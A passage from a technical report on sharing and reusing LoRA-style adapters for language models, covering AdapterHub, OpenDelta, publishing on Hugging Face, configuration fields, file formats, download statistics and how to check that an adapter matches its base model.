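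Fusion also loses much of the size advantage of adapters. If the query, key and value matrices are each 768 by 768, the 12 fusion layers in BERT-base have 21 million parameters, about 24 times as many as a typical adapter for that model. *I2I* (2023) puts the addition at 20% to 40% of the base model for each target task. Users also have to keep all the source adapters, and the computation needed to run them grows in proportion to their number. Pfeiffer and colleagues cite later tests in which removing the least active adapters made the model faster with almost no loss of accuracy.

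*AdapterDistillation* (2023) avoids the extra layer at inference. It trains an adapter for the new task, transfers knowledge from existing adapters into it in a second round of training, and then runs only the new adapter. The result is an ordinary adapter file, as easy to share as any other.

### The Adapters library and the move to Hugging Face

The first AdapterHub library was a modified copy of Transformers, so its developers had to bring over every change to the original. In November 2023 the team described a replacement, called Adapters, that works as an add-on. A user loads a model with the normal Transformers library, then adds the adapter functions with a single call. According to the paper *Adapters*, the number of adapter methods went from 2 to 10 and the number of supported model designs from 3 to 20. Besides bottleneck adapters and LoRA, the methods included prefix tuning, which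 adds trained vectors to the attention keys and values, and (IA)³, which only rescales some of the model's activations.

The team tested these methods on RoBERTa-base with 11 tasks. Each method's best score, averaged over the tasks, ranged from 82.0 to 85.8, compared with 84.9 for full fine-tuning and 85.2 for LoRA. The adapter methods had a slight advantage because each score is the best from a search over settings, and they had more settings to search.

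The library also turned stacking and fusion into two of six building blocks, which users can nest inside one another:

| Block | What it does |
|---|---|
| Stack | Passes the output of one adapter to the next, as in *MAD-X* |
| Fuse | Mixes adapters with a trained fusion layer |
| Split | Sends different parts of one input to different adapters, such as the first 64 tokens to one and the next 64 to another |
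| BatchSplit | Sends different inputs in a batch to different adapters |
| Parallel | Runs several adapters on the same input, each with its own prediction head |
| Average | Takes a weighted average of the adapters' outputs, for example 30% and 70% |

PEFT and other libraries of the time, the team argued, had concentrated on training few parameters and largely neglected composition.

AdapterHub's *Integration with Hugging Face’s Model Hub* describes how to publish an adapter with one function call, which replaces the zip file, the hand-written card and the pull request. The call creates a repository under the author's name, generates a default card and uploads the adapter. AdapterHub's website lists new uploads automatically, and the author can add a tag for the training dataset to help the site categorize the adapter. Running the call again adds a new commit to the same repository.

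The team also moved the old collection to Hugging Face, and the library redirects requests for the old hub to it. New names look like AdapterHub/roberta-base-pf-imdb, which gives the owner, the base model, the preset ("pf" for "pfeiffer") and the dataset. Only the owner's name is fixed, and other authors can name their repositories freely. Users can now also request a particular revision and share a whole composition, such as three adapters with their fusion layer and prediction head. By late 2023 they had access to more than 700 adapters.

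### OpenDelta and DeltaCenter

Shengding Hu, Ding and colleagues (2023) at Tsinghua University developed a rival library. (Edward Hu, the first author of *LoRA*, is a different person.) In *OpenDelta*, they call any adapter a "delta", but the term does not cover full-size deltas like Vicuna's. They criticized AdapterHub for copying a specific version of Transformers and supporting only a fixed list of models.

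OpenDelta instead changes a model after it has been loaded into memory. The user names the parts to adapt, such as "attention", and the library finds every part whose name ends with that word. It then wraps the function that each part runs so that the data also passes through the adapter. If the library can't otherwise determine the sizes of the adapter's matrices, it runs a dummy input through the model and reads them off. In principle this works with models the developers have never seen, but the automatic settings fail on models with unusual structures.

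In the paper's demonstration, one base model uses three adapters on a question about Newton and Einstein. The first corrects the question's grammar, the second identifies its topic as science, and the third answers it with "Physicists".

DeltaCenter was the group's planned hub. Its card, which is still in OpenDelta's code, had fields for the base model, adapter type, training tasks and datasets, file size and licence. It also had fields for the test dataset, metric and score, which would have let users compare adapters before downloading them. Most fields were optional. The licence field defaulted to Apache 2.0, a permissive licence, so an author who didn't consider licensing would have published under it.

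OpenDelta's most useful idea for sharing was a check for mismatched base models. When an author saves an adapter, the software also saves a hash of the base model, a short code that changes if the model does. When a user loads the adapter, the software computes the hash again and warns if the two differ, but the user can still go ahead. If the file contains no hash, the software reports that the check has passed and that the adapter is safe to use.

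OpenDelta had no single place for uploads. Its code sends files to DeltaCenter, while *Save and Share the Delta* tells authors to upload to Hugging Face and then transfer the repository to an organization called DeltaHub. OpenDelta also couldn't save a composition of several adapters, whereas the Adapters library can.

### What is still maintained

Of these projects, only the Adapters library shows signs of recent development, and there are not many of them.

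| Project | Latest known activity | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| AdapterHub's card repository | Last change in May 2024 | Archived, with its adapters moved to Hugging Face |
| AdapterHub's documentation | Online in August 2026 | Describes the current library |
| Adapters library | Code change in October 2025; release 1.2.0 in May 2025 | Works, but only with an older version of Transformers |
| OpenDelta | Code change in September 2024; last announced release in October 2022 | Not archived, but apparently inactive |
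| DeltaCenter | Website "under construction" in October 2022 | No sign that it opened fully |

In April 2026, AdapterHub's newest release was still *adapters 1.2.0* (2025). It requires Transformers 4.51.3 or a later 4.51 release, so it can't be used with a base model that needs 4.52 or later. This hardly matters for stacking or fusing adapters on BERT, RoBERTa or XLM-R, but it is a good reason to use PEFT for a new project on a recent language model. OpenDelta is harder to recommend even for older models, since it lists a 2022 version of Transformers as the latest it was tested with.

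### The case for and against curation

When AdapterHub moved to Hugging Face, it kept the features that programs use: a configuration file next to the weights, download by name, and search by base model. Authors no longer had to use the shared list of tasks or submit a pull request, and their cards were no longer checked. Adapters still have cards, but the software now writes a default one and the author decides how much to add.

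Curation made adapters easier to combine. Using the NER adapter in Quechua requires a Quechua language adapter with the right base model and a compatible design. When adapters are labelled from a shared list of languages and architectures, users can look it up directly, but on a hub with free-form cards, finding it depends on whether the author mentioned the language.

But it also made contributing slow, because an author had to find a server for the weights, write the card and wait for a pull request to be merged, even though the file was only a few megabytes. Outside contributors normally need a fork (a personal copy of the repository) to send a pull request, and AdapterHub had only 43 forks in early 2025. Some people may have deleted theirs, but this suggests a few dozen outside contributors at most over nearly four years. The repository held only the cards, so an adapter could become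 unavailable if the server hosting its weights shut down.

The task list also suited later adapters poorly. "Sentiment, SST-2" completely describes a 2020 classifier, but it's much less clear where to file vynr1504's chess adapter or an adapter that improves an agent's use of the command line. A contributor would first have had to propose a new category for each.

Nobody seems to have measured whether AdapterHub's adapters were better than uncurated ones, and there is little reason to think that checking the form of a card made them better. Automated checks that don't delay contributors still seem worthwhile, and later hubs dropped more of them than necessary. Software could fill in the base model, its hash and the adapter's design at upload, and reject files that lack them. Human curation makes most sense for small collections whose adapters have to work together, such as a set of language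 adapters for one base model.

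## Publishing an adapter on a general model hub

Most language-model adapter authors now publish on Hugging Face's Hub, which does not require a review before an adapter goes online. Authors therefore have to do the checks that AdapterHub's scripts once did, and several more. The most useful check is to download the published adapter onto a different machine and see whether it still works.

### The procedure

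Suppose an author has used PEFT to train a rank-16 LoRA adapter on all seven projections of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to handle insurance claims.

1. Save the adapter to a folder with `save_pretrained`. PEFT writes the weights (`adapter_model.safetensors`), the adapter configuration (`adapter_config.json`) and a draft model card (`README.md`). Save the tokenizer to the same folder with a separate command.
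2. Inspect the files. The weights file should have 448 matrices, an A and a B for each of seven projections in 32 layers. If every B is zero, the adapter has no effect, probably because the author saved it before training.
3. Complete the card, including the base model and the licence.
4. Upload the folder. PEFT's `push_to_hub` saves and uploads in one step, as Hugging Face's *Quicktour* shows, but uploading the folder ensures that the published files are the ones the author inspected.
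5. Reload the adapter on a clean machine, with no copy of the base model and none of the author's settings. Turn off random sampling and compare a few answers with answers from before the upload. Then disable the adapter and ask again. If no answer changes, the adapter probably isn't attached.

This code does the reloading. The two commit hashes fix the versions of the base model and the adapter.

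```python
from transformers import AutoModelForCausalLM, AutoTokenizer
from peft import PeftModel

base = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained(
    "meta-llama/Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct", revision="BASE_COMMIT")
model = PeftModel.from_pretrained(
    base, "your-name/claims-adapter", revision="ADAPTER_COMMIT")
tokenizer = AutoTokenizer.from_pretrained("your-name/claims-adapter")
```

One common problem that appears only at this last step comes from the adapter's name. PEFT calls an adapter "default" unless the author chooses another name, and it saves an adapter with any other name in a subfolder. The loader looks for the configuration at the top level, so a user who gives only the repository's name gets an error. Kliukovkin (2026), in *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?*, found that 1,246 of 8,530 adapter repositories (15%) had no configuration at the top level. Subfolders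 and files in other formats are both likely causes.

Adapter authors can also overlook access to the base model, since they already have it. Meta makes users accept its licence before they can download Llama, so a public adapter for Llama is no use to somebody without access. In *When Models Meet Users*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) sorted 331 Hugging Face discussions about general language models by topic. Access and licensing made up 28% of the topics raised, the largest share, and Llama was the main source of complaints.

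### The configuration, field by field

The weights file is a list of matrices with names such as `base_model.model.model.layers.0.self_attn.q_proj.lora_A.weight`. PEFT uses each name to put the matrix in the right layer and reads everything else it needs from the configuration.

| Field | What it sets | If it is wrong or missing |
|---|---|---|
| `peft_type` | The adapter method, such as LORA | PEFT builds the wrong kind of adapter or can't load it |
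| `base_model_name_or_path` | Where to find the base model | The loader fails or fetches a different model |
| `revision` | The version of the base model | Users may get a newer version than the author had |
| `task_type` | The kind of model, such as CAUSAL_LM for text generation | Some loading functions can't choose the right model class |
| `r` | The rank (default 8) | The matrices have the wrong size and loading fails |
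| `lora_alpha` | The constant α (default 8) | The adapter runs at the wrong strength |
| `use_rslora` | Whether to divide α by √*r* instead of *r* | The adapter runs at the wrong strength |
| `target_modules` | Which layers have LoRA matrices | PEFT may leave out part of the adapter |
| `rank_pattern`, `alpha_pattern` | Layers with a different rank or α | A wrong rank causes an error, a wrong α only changes the strength |
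| `modules_to_save` | Layers the author trained in full | Those layers keep their old or random weights |
| `use_dora` | Whether this is a DoRA adapter | PEFT ignores the trained sizes of the weights |
| `layer_replication` | Layers of the base model to repeat | The adapter has weights for layers that don't exist |
| `bias` | Whether the author also trained bias terms | The trained biases may not load |
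| `inference_mode`, `lora_dropout` | Settings for further training | No effect on ordinary use |

An incorrect rank makes loading fail, but an adapter with an incorrect α loads normally, so the error is harder to notice. If the author trained with *r* = 16 and α = 32, the scaling factor *s* = α/*r* is 2. If α is missing from the file, PEFT uses 8, which reduces *s* to 0.5. The adapter then runs at a quarter of its intended strength, and a user would probably conclude that the adapter itself is poor.

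Configurations written by hand need particular care, because Hugging Face's *PEFT checkpoint format* gives `peft_type` and `target_modules` as the minimum and says it is fine to leave out any setting one doesn't understand, such as `use_rslora`. Leaving out `use_rslora` is safe only if the author trained with the ordinary scaling rule. If the author used the square-root rule at rank 16, the omission cuts the adapter's strength to a quarter.

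The same guide says that settings for the starting values of A and B don't matter for loading. This is usually true, but PiSSA is an exception. PiSSA takes the strongest components of W as the starting values B₀A₀ and subtracts them from W before training. Leaving out the scaling factor, the trained model's weights are

W − B₀A₀ + BA

A user who attaches BA to the ordinary base model gets W + BA instead of the correct weights, W + BA − B₀A₀. PEFT can convert the trained adapter into an ordinary one for the difference BA − B₀A₀, as Hugging Face's *LoRA* guide explains. The converted adapter can have twice the rank, so its file can be twice as large.

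`target_modules` lists the endings of layer names, so "q_proj" matches the query projection in every layer. In a model that also processes images, it may match layers in the image part too. `rank_pattern` sets a different rank for particular layers and accepts regular expressions, but the guide advises writing the full layer name instead of a complicated pattern.

An older version of PEFT may also fail to load a newer configuration and give an "unexpected keyword argument" error, as PEFT's *DOC Add entry to solve unknown config argument* describes. PEFT's developers have since made loading more tolerant, but this doesn't help people who still have the old version. Updating PEFT solves the problem, as does deleting the unknown field if it is set to its default value.

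### How the loader and the Hub identify the base model

A published adapter lists its base model in two places, and the two entries are not guaranteed to match. The loader reads the entry in the configuration, and the Hub reads the one in the metadata at the top of the model card.

Hugging Face's *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* describes how Transformers can load the base model automatically. When a user loads a repository that contains `adapter_config.json`, the library reads `base_model_name_or_path`, loads that model and attaches the adapter. This is convenient, but it relies on the path the author used during training. If that path was a folder on the author's computer, such as `/home/anna/llama`, loading fails everywhere else. If it pointed to a 4-bit copy, users get the 4-bit copy even if they have enough memory for the original. Naming the base model and the adapter explicitly, as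 in the code above, avoids these problems and makes a base mismatch easier to spot.

The metadata for the claims adapter could look like this:

```yaml
base_model: meta-llama/Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct
base_model_relation: adapter
library_name: peft
license: llama3.1
datasets:
- your-name/claims-conversations
```

The Hub links the adapter to the model named in `base_model` and lists the adapter on that model's page. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, the Hub sorts derivatives into adapters, fine-tunes, merges and quantized versions. It normally infers the relation, but authors can state it with `base_model_relation`. For a merge, authors list several base models.

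The full tree is a chain of such links, which probably explains the odd tree for vynr1504's chess adapter. If the card of its 4-bit base model lists the Instruct model as its base, and the Instruct model's card lists plain Llama-3.1-8B, the Hub can follow the links to a model the author never used. The tree is useful for finding related models, but not for determining which model to load.

It also depends on people filling in the tag. In August 2024, the Hugging Face employee davanstrien opened a pull request, *Add base_model metadata*, to add the missing line to someone else's model, and the owner accepted it. When the Hub had about 889,000 models, Librarian Bots' *Base model explorer* found that only 38% had the tag. Some of the rest were correctly untagged, because a model trained from scratch has no base model to name.

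### What the two files can leave out

A published adapter may have the correct weights and configuration and still not reproduce the author's model. The parts most often left out are the chat template, added tokens and any layers trained outside the LoRA matrices.

A chat template turns a conversation into a single text for the model, marking where each turn starts. If the author trained with one template and the user's software applies another, the adapter gets inputs unlike its training data. The template is stored with the tokenizer, which PEFT doesn't save with the adapter, so the author has to add the tokenizer's files. If training used a fixed system prompt, the model card should include it.

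New tokens need new rows in the model's embedding table, which turns each token into a list of numbers. For Llama-3.1-8B, the table has 128,256 rows of 4,096 numbers. There are three ways to train and publish new rows:

| Method | What the author publishes | Size in 32-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| `trainable_token_indices`, for six tokens | Six rows | 0.1 MB |
| LoRA on the table at rank 16 | Two thin matrices | 8.5 MB |
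| `modules_to_save` | The whole table | 2.1 GB |

The first method is usually best for a few tokens, because it leaves the other rows unchanged. The second may produce a larger file than the table suggests. Hugging Face's *PEFT documentation* notes that PEFT automatically saves the embedding layer itself when it is among the target layers, so an author who expected a 168 MB adapter may get a file of several gigabytes.

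The user's base model also needs the extra rows before the adapter can be attached. *Resize embeddings on Peft model*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, recommends loading the tokenizer first, enlarging the base model's embedding table to match it, and then attaching the adapter. The reloading code therefore needs the tokenizer line moved to the top and a resizing line added after the base model is loaded. The card should include the resizing line.

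Classifiers have a similar problem. When an author loads an ordinary language model as a classifier, the library creates an output layer with random weights and warns that it needs training, so the author trains it together with the adapter. If the layer isn't listed in `modules_to_save`, PEFT may not publish it, in which case each user gets a different random layer. The author may not notice, because the trained layer is still in memory on the original machine.

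### Other file formats

According to Hugging Face's checkpoint guide, there is no generally agreed format for adapters. Programs store the same values in A and B, but they name the matrices differently and keep α in different places.

| Format | Files | Where α is | Main software |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEFT | Weights and a configuration | In the configuration | PEFT, Transformers, vLLM, SGLang |
| GGUF adapter | One file | In the file's header | llama.cpp |
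| Diffusers | One weights file | In the header, in newer files | Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image models |
| Community image format | One weights file | Next to each pair of matrices | Kohya's training scripts and most image programs |

Converting an adapter to PEFT format mostly means renaming matrices and writing a configuration. Thinking Machines Lab's converter for Tinker adapters needs only the base model's configuration, not its weights, so it runs quickly on a small machine. It rejects adapters for DeepSeek V3.1, which vLLM and SGLang can't serve with LoRA, so the author has to merge those adapters into the base model.

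llama.cpp, the program behind many tools for running models on personal computers, comes with a script that turns a PEFT folder into a GGUF adapter. The user then loads the base model as one GGUF file and the adapter as another. The script handles ordinary LoRA matrices, but adapters with a complete embedding table or other fully trained layers generally need merging first. In practice, most GGUF files on the Hub are complete models. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* recommends putting quantized versions in a separate repository and linking them with `base_model`.

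The largest risk in conversion is losing α. Kohya's scripts set α to 1 by default, so a rank-32 adapter has *s* = 1/32. Many programs set α equal to the rank if the file doesn't contain it, which gives *s* = 1. An adapter that loses its α is then applied 32 times too strongly, and the images are usually badly distorted. A safe converter either copies α or multiplies it into one of the matrices. In a language model, the same mistake might only make the text slightly strange, so authors should compare outputs before and after converting.

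### Image-model hubs

People who make images with AI shared adapters widely before most language model users did, and developed different habits. Their best-known hub is Civitai, which opened in 2022. It also hosts full checkpoints, but many of its uploads are LoRA adapters for a particular character, art style, type of clothing or pose.

An adapter's page on Civitai can have several versions, each with its own file, base model, trigger words and preview images. A trigger word is one the author put in the training captions to stand for the new subject. Someone training an adapter on 30 drawings of an invented dragon might caption each one "zorvex dragon, flying over a town" or "zorvex dragon, asleep". Training links "zorvex" to whatever the drawings have in common. A user who leaves the word out may get an ordinary dragon and could easily think the adapter is broken.

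Preview images show what an image adapter can do, and often come with the prompt, random seed, adapter strength and other settings. Users can try to generate the same picture from these, which tests the download, the base model and the settings together. Few language-model adapters come with anything as practical, though their publishers could easily include five prompts with the base model's answers next to the adapter's.

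Preview images are weak evidence of quality, because authors choose the best ones from what may be hundreds. A better set would use fixed seeds, show every result, and include the same prompts with the adapter switched off. The base-model label often gives only the name of a family, such as SDXL, whose models can differ a great deal.

Hugging Face also hosts many image adapters. Interconnects reported that a model from the FLUX.1 image family had more fine-tunes and adapters there than any other model, despite its non-commercial licence. Image adapter repositories often have no `adapter_config.json`, so a search based on PEFT's files misses them.

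### What to put on the card

Hugging Face recommends that a model card describe the model, its intended uses and limitations, its training, the datasets and the evaluation results. An adapter's card needs some further details.

| Item | What to include |
|---|---|
| Base model | Repository, commit hash, and whether training used a 16-bit or 4-bit copy |
| Adapter | Method, rank, α, scaling rule, target layers and PEFT version |
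| Input | Chat template, system prompt or trigger words, and any added tokens |
| Training data | Source, number of examples, licence, and a link if the data is public |
| Results | Scores for the base model and the adapter on the same test, with the number of questions |
| Limits | Intended use, known failures, and skills that got worse |
| Licence | Terms for the adapter and a link to the base model's licence |
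| Example | Working code with one prompt and the expected answer |
| Changes | What is different in each version, and a link to any replacement |

Readers most need the results, which vynr1504's otherwise careful chess page lacks. A score for the adapter alone isn't enough, because the base model may score as well without it.

The base model's licence may set conditions for fine-tuned models. Llama 3.1's, for example, requires their names to begin with "Llama". It's debatable whether an adapter counts as a derivative of the base model, since it contains none of the model's weights. But following the terms is easier than arguing that they don't apply, so our example author should rename the claims adapter accordingly.

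Model cards often fall well short of this. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* compared 1.86 million models on Hugging Face with the models they came from. Child models tended to have shorter cards than their parents, with more templated and automatically generated text. They also tended to have more permissive licences, often in violation of the original terms. This may be unintentional, since a default or a copied card is enough to cause it.

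Some cards have almost no content. One PEFT card from May 2026 on Hugging Face still has the title "Model Card for Model ID", and "[More Information Needed]" where the developer's name should be. Its metadata lists only the library and a "lora" tag, not the base model. The weights may be fine, but a user would have to open the configuration to find out which base model they are for.

### How many adapters there are, and who downloads them

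The best recent data comes from Kliukovkin's census of 24 November 2026. It covers repositories that authors had tagged as adapters of seven popular base models: three Llama, three Qwen3 and one from Mistral. Of the 8,530 repositories, 7,051 had a LoRA configuration with a valid rank.

The median rank was 16, and 41% of the adapters had that rank. Only 2% had a rank above 128. Ranks were higher for larger models, with a median of 64 for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3. Three quarters of the adapters covered all seven projections, and just under 10% covered only the query and value projections. Most authors therefore override PEFT's default, which is consistent with Schulman's finding that attention-only adapters do worse.

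The median adapter file for an 8-billion-parameter model was 160 MiB, the same as the rank-16 example for Llama-3.1-8B at the start of this report. Most files use 32-bit numbers, so authors could halve the download by saving in 16 bits. Rounding an adapter this way is much less risky than rounding a merged model, because the small numbers in A and B stay separate from the large weights.

Ten authors published 32% of the adapters, and the census includes duplicates and several checkpoints from the same training run, so the typical values may partly reflect the habits of a few prolific people.

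Downloads were concentrated, but other counts make them look far more so:

| Count | What it covers | Concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Kliukovkin's census, November 2026 | 7,051 LoRA adapters of seven base models, downloads over 30 days | Top 1% took 30%, top 10% took 51% |
| Earlier snapshot from the *ServerlessLoRA* paper, as Kliukovkin reports | 156,438 adapter repositories | Top 10% took 94.2% |
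| Hugging Face's report, March 2026 | More than 2 million public models of all kinds | Top 0.01% took 49.6% |
| Hugging Face's report, August 2026 | 2.96 million public models of all kinds | Top 1.5% took 99.2% |

The first two rows differ in coverage, so they don't show that adapter downloads have become more evenly spread. The census covers only popular base models and one month. A broader snapshot probably includes many abandoned adapters for models that few people still use, which makes the top 10% look more dominant. Automatic downloads could make a single month look more even, because a program that fetches every repository a few times adds the same number of downloads to popular and unpopular ones.

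The other two rows aren't specific to adapters, and their figures are inconsistent. In March, Hugging Face (2026) put the share of models with fewer than 200 downloads at about half. In August, The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) put it at 85.6%. New models can't explain the difference, because even if every model added since the Hub reached 2 million had fewer than 200 downloads, the share would be only about two thirds. The two reports must have counted models or downloads differently.

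Downloads are also a poor measure of use. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) counts any request for a model's files as a download, so an automated test that fetches a model every hour adds thousands a year, while a company that downloads an adapter once and serves it to a million people adds one. Reported totals also vary: *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) covers 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models over five years, while the August report gives 1.55 billion for a single small model in seven months.

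Counts of derivatives have similar problems. These are the figures for Alibaba's Qwen, the most popular family of base models:

| Source | Qwen derivatives |
|---|---|
| Hugging Face, March 2026 | More than 113,000 |
| Hugging Face, March 2026, with every model that has a Qwen tag | More than 200,000 |
| Hugging Face, August 2026 | 151,448 |
| Alibaba, August 2026 | More than 300,000 |

The August figure comes from a passage quoted by Constellation Research, which also gives a growth rate of 180 to 210 new repositories a day. That rate would add about 30,000 repositories in five months, compared with the 38,000 added since March, so the first and third rows are roughly consistent. Alibaba gave its much higher number in a statement to Fortune and may have included models on other sites or without a base-model tag. Lambert and Brand use the narrowest definition, which leaves out derivatives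 with five or fewer downloads and copies converted for local use, such as GGUF files.

The four figures count all derivatives, including full fine-tunes, merges and quantized copies as well as adapters. Filtering the Hub by the "adapter" relation gives a closer estimate of the number of adapters, but it misses any that don't list their base model.

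## Checking that an adapter fits its base model and reproducing its results

An adapter can load without an error and still be attached to the wrong model, run at the wrong strength or get its input in the wrong chat template. The output is usually still fluent, so reading a few answers won't reveal the problem. The best check is to reproduce a result that the adapter's author published, using the same versions of everything that affects it.

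### What has to stay the same

| Component | What to record | What a mistake looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Repository and commit hash | Load failure if the shapes differ, otherwise plausible but worse output |
| Adapter file | SHA-256 hash of the weights | Load failure if the file is damaged; different output or no effect if it is the wrong checkpoint |
| Software | Versions of PyTorch, Transformers, PEFT and any serving program | Load failure, or some layers left out without an error |
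| Number format | 16-bit, or the quantization method and its settings | Usually slightly different output, sometimes a load failure |
| Tokenizer and chat template | The files themselves | Load failure if the vocabulary sizes differ, otherwise worse output |
| Scaling | α, rank and scaling rule | No error, but an effect that is too weak or too strong |
| Decoding | Sampling settings, maximum length and stop strings | A different score from the same model |

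The Hub displays the SHA-256 hash, a code of 64 characters, for every large file.

Mistakes that stop an adapter from loading are the easiest to fix. In the forum thread *HTTPError*, a user's configuration named no base model, so the loader requested a repository called "None" and got a "not found" error. In another thread, *KeyError*, a classifier wouldn't load onto a 4-bit base model. According to the reply, the classifier's author had saved parts of the output layer instead of the whole layer.

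A base model's name doesn't identify a specific version, because the owner can upload new weights or a new chat template under the same name. The `revision` field in the adapter configuration can specify the version, but it is optional and is empty in Hugging Face's example. *PorTAL for Qwen3-4B*, published by the financial software company Ramp, is a better example because it gives the full commit hash of the matching base model.

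The same adapter file can also give slightly different results in different versions of a library. Hugging Face explains that PEFT has converted 16-bit adapter weights to 32 bits where appropriate since version 0.12.0. An older version may therefore do the same arithmetic less precisely.

Prompt format and test settings can make much larger differences. Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026), in *Audit Before You Merge*, measured 4.3% for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, although its published score is about 30%. They attribute the gap to the test program, which sent the problems as raw text without the chat template. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 70.7% on GSM8K with the standard test program, but 81.4% on the first 500 questions with four worked examples in the prompt. Neither case involved an adapter. A reported score such as "81% on GSM8K" is therefore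 hard to reproduce without the prompt.

Small differences in score are often noise. A score near 70% on GSM8K's 1,319 test questions has a standard error of about 1.3 points, and with 200 questions it would be 3.2. Training an adapter again adds more variation. In *Heirloom*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) repeated some training runs with identical data and settings, and the two results differed by an average of 2.4 points for one base model and 3.0 for another. Their small test sets account for part of this, but a retrained adapter that scores two points lower isn't necessarily worse.

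### A reproducible way to load an adapter

1. Download the base model and the adapter at fixed commits, and compare the hash of the adapter's weights with the one the author gives. Load both from local folders from then on.
2. Install the library versions the author used. If the card doesn't list them, choose versions from around the date of the upload.
3. Load the tokenizer from the adapter's repository. Format one conversation with the chat template and compare the resulting text with the author's example, character by character.
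4. Load the base model in the number format the author used for testing, and enlarge its embedding table if the adapter adds tokens.
5. Attach the adapter, and treat any warning about missing or unexpected weights as a failure. PEFT's `get_layer_status`, which Hugging Face documents, lists the layers that have an adapter and shows whether it is active. An adapter for all seven projections of Llama-3.1-8B should appear in 224 places.
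6. Turn off random sampling and run the author's example prompts with the adapter on. Then call `disable_adapters`, run them again, and check that the answers change.
7. Run the author's test with the adapter on and off, and compare both scores with the published ones.

The score with the adapter off helps find the cause of a problem. If it differs from the author's, the fault lies in the base model, the prompt or the test settings. If it matches and only the score with the adapter on is low, the likely causes are the adapter file, its scaling, or layers the software left out.

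Even a correct setup may not give exactly the same text. The rounding of intermediate results varies with the GPU and batch size, which can change one token and then everything after it. The probabilities for the first token of each answer are a better comparison, since they should be almost equal.

### Why an adapter loads on the wrong version

PEFT attaches a LoRA adapter if the base model has layers with the right names and matrix shapes. The 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 have the same layer names and shapes, so an adapter for one loads on the other even though their weights are different.

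The difference matters because training fits A to one base model. Each row of A measures how far the layer's input, x, points in a certain direction, and B turns these measurements into a correction. As *GRAFT* (Dinh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out, x comes from the base model, so A learns the directions that model uses.

Suppose a layer has a width of two, the old base model represents insurance text as (1, 0) and all other text as (0, 1), and the adapter has learned A = (1, 0). Its measurement is then 1 for insurance text and 0 for all other text. If a new version of the base model represents insurance text as (0.6, 0.8) and other text as (0.8, −0.6), the same A gives 0.6 for insurance text and 0.8 for other text. The correction is now too weak for insurance text and also changes the output for text it should not affect.

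How much this matters depends on how far apart the two versions are. The cleanest measurement comes from Chen and colleagues, who trained personal adapters to predict which of 15 tags a user would give a film. They then copied the adapters from Qwen3-4B to Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a later version with the same shapes:

| Setup | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Old base, personal adapter | 58.9% |
| New base, personal adapter copied from the old base | 51.6% |
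| New base, personal adapter retrained | 58.3% |
| New base, general film-tagging adapter | 44.5% |

Copying made the result worse for 18 of 19 users and changed 23% of the answers that had been correct. But the copied adapter kept about half of the benefit of personalization, scoring 7.1 points above the general adapter, compared with 13.8 points for retraining. A user who saw only the 51.6% could easily have concluded that the adapter worked but wasn't very good.

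Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ReLoRA*, found a similar pattern with simulated updates. They trained Llama-3.1-8B further on biomedical papers, then shopping reviews, then computer science papers, then news, and tested an old adapter after each stage. The adapter always did worse than on the original model but better than no adapter. Among the updated models, it did best on the last, which had been changed the most times, so the amount of further training alone doesn't predict how much performance drops.

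Some adapters transfer with almost no loss. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) trained adapters to resist misuse, using pre-trained Qwen, Gemma and Llama models, then applied them to the instruction-tuned versions without further training. They did about as well overall as adapters trained directly on those versions, though the direct ones seemed better against attacks spread over several turns. *PortLLM* (2024) proposes copying as a general way to keep adapters usable when a model is updated. Chen and colleagues' result shows that it isn't safe to assume copying will work, even between two versions of the same model. Anyone with a good reason to use an adapter on a related version should test it there and name both versions when reporting the result.

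### An audit of public adapters

Aharon and colleagues wanted to merge several public adapters into Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and discovered that some of their candidates were unsuitable. They now recommend two checks before any merge:

1. The base model named in the adapter configuration must be exactly the model the user has.
2. The adapter's total norm, which measures the overall size of its change to the weights, must be above 1.0.

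The total norm is

N = √(Σ ‖sBA‖²)

where ‖sBA‖² is the sum of the squares of all entries in sBA, and Σ adds this up over all the adapted matrices. There is no need to build the full-size product, because ‖BA‖² equals the sum of the diagonal entries of (BᵀB)(AAᵀ), and both of those matrices are only *r* by *r*.

One adapter, described as a code specialist, was a silent no-op, meaning that it loaded properly but had no noticeable effect. On each of ten short prompts, the model chose the same next token with and without it. The adapter's file was 160 MB, a normal size for rank 16, but its norm was only 0.02. If it covers all seven projections, the typical change to a weight is about 0.0000002.

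The threshold of 1.0 is less reliable than this example suggests. For an adapter on all seven projections of Llama-3.1-8B, it corresponds to a typical change of 0.000012 per weight, and many small changes can add up to a useful effect. Aharon and colleagues report that any threshold from 0.1 to 1.5 gives the same decisions, but one of the adapters they accepted has a norm of 1.07, so a threshold of 1.5 would have excluded it. A low norm is a good reason to compare outputs with the adapter on and off before deciding whether to reject it.

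#### How common mismatches are

To estimate how common these problems are, they searched Hugging Face for adapters for two base models and randomly sampled 40 from each set of results.

| | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Loadable | 35 | 27 | 62 |
| Different base model | 15 | 26 | 41 (66% of loadable) |
| Norm too low | 10 | 1 | 11 (18% of loadable) |
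| Passed both checks | 6 | 0 | 6 (7.5% of sampled) |

The search was for "mistral 7b" and similar terms, and nearly all the results were adapters for version 0.1 or 0.2 of the model. As the paper acknowledges, those adapters may work perfectly on the versions they were made for, so it would be wrong to conclude that 92.5% of public adapters are defective. The 66% measures how often a search result is for a different model from the one the user has in mind, which is a good reason to read the configuration. Finding out how many authors give the wrong base model would require comparing each adapter's page with its configuration or training record.

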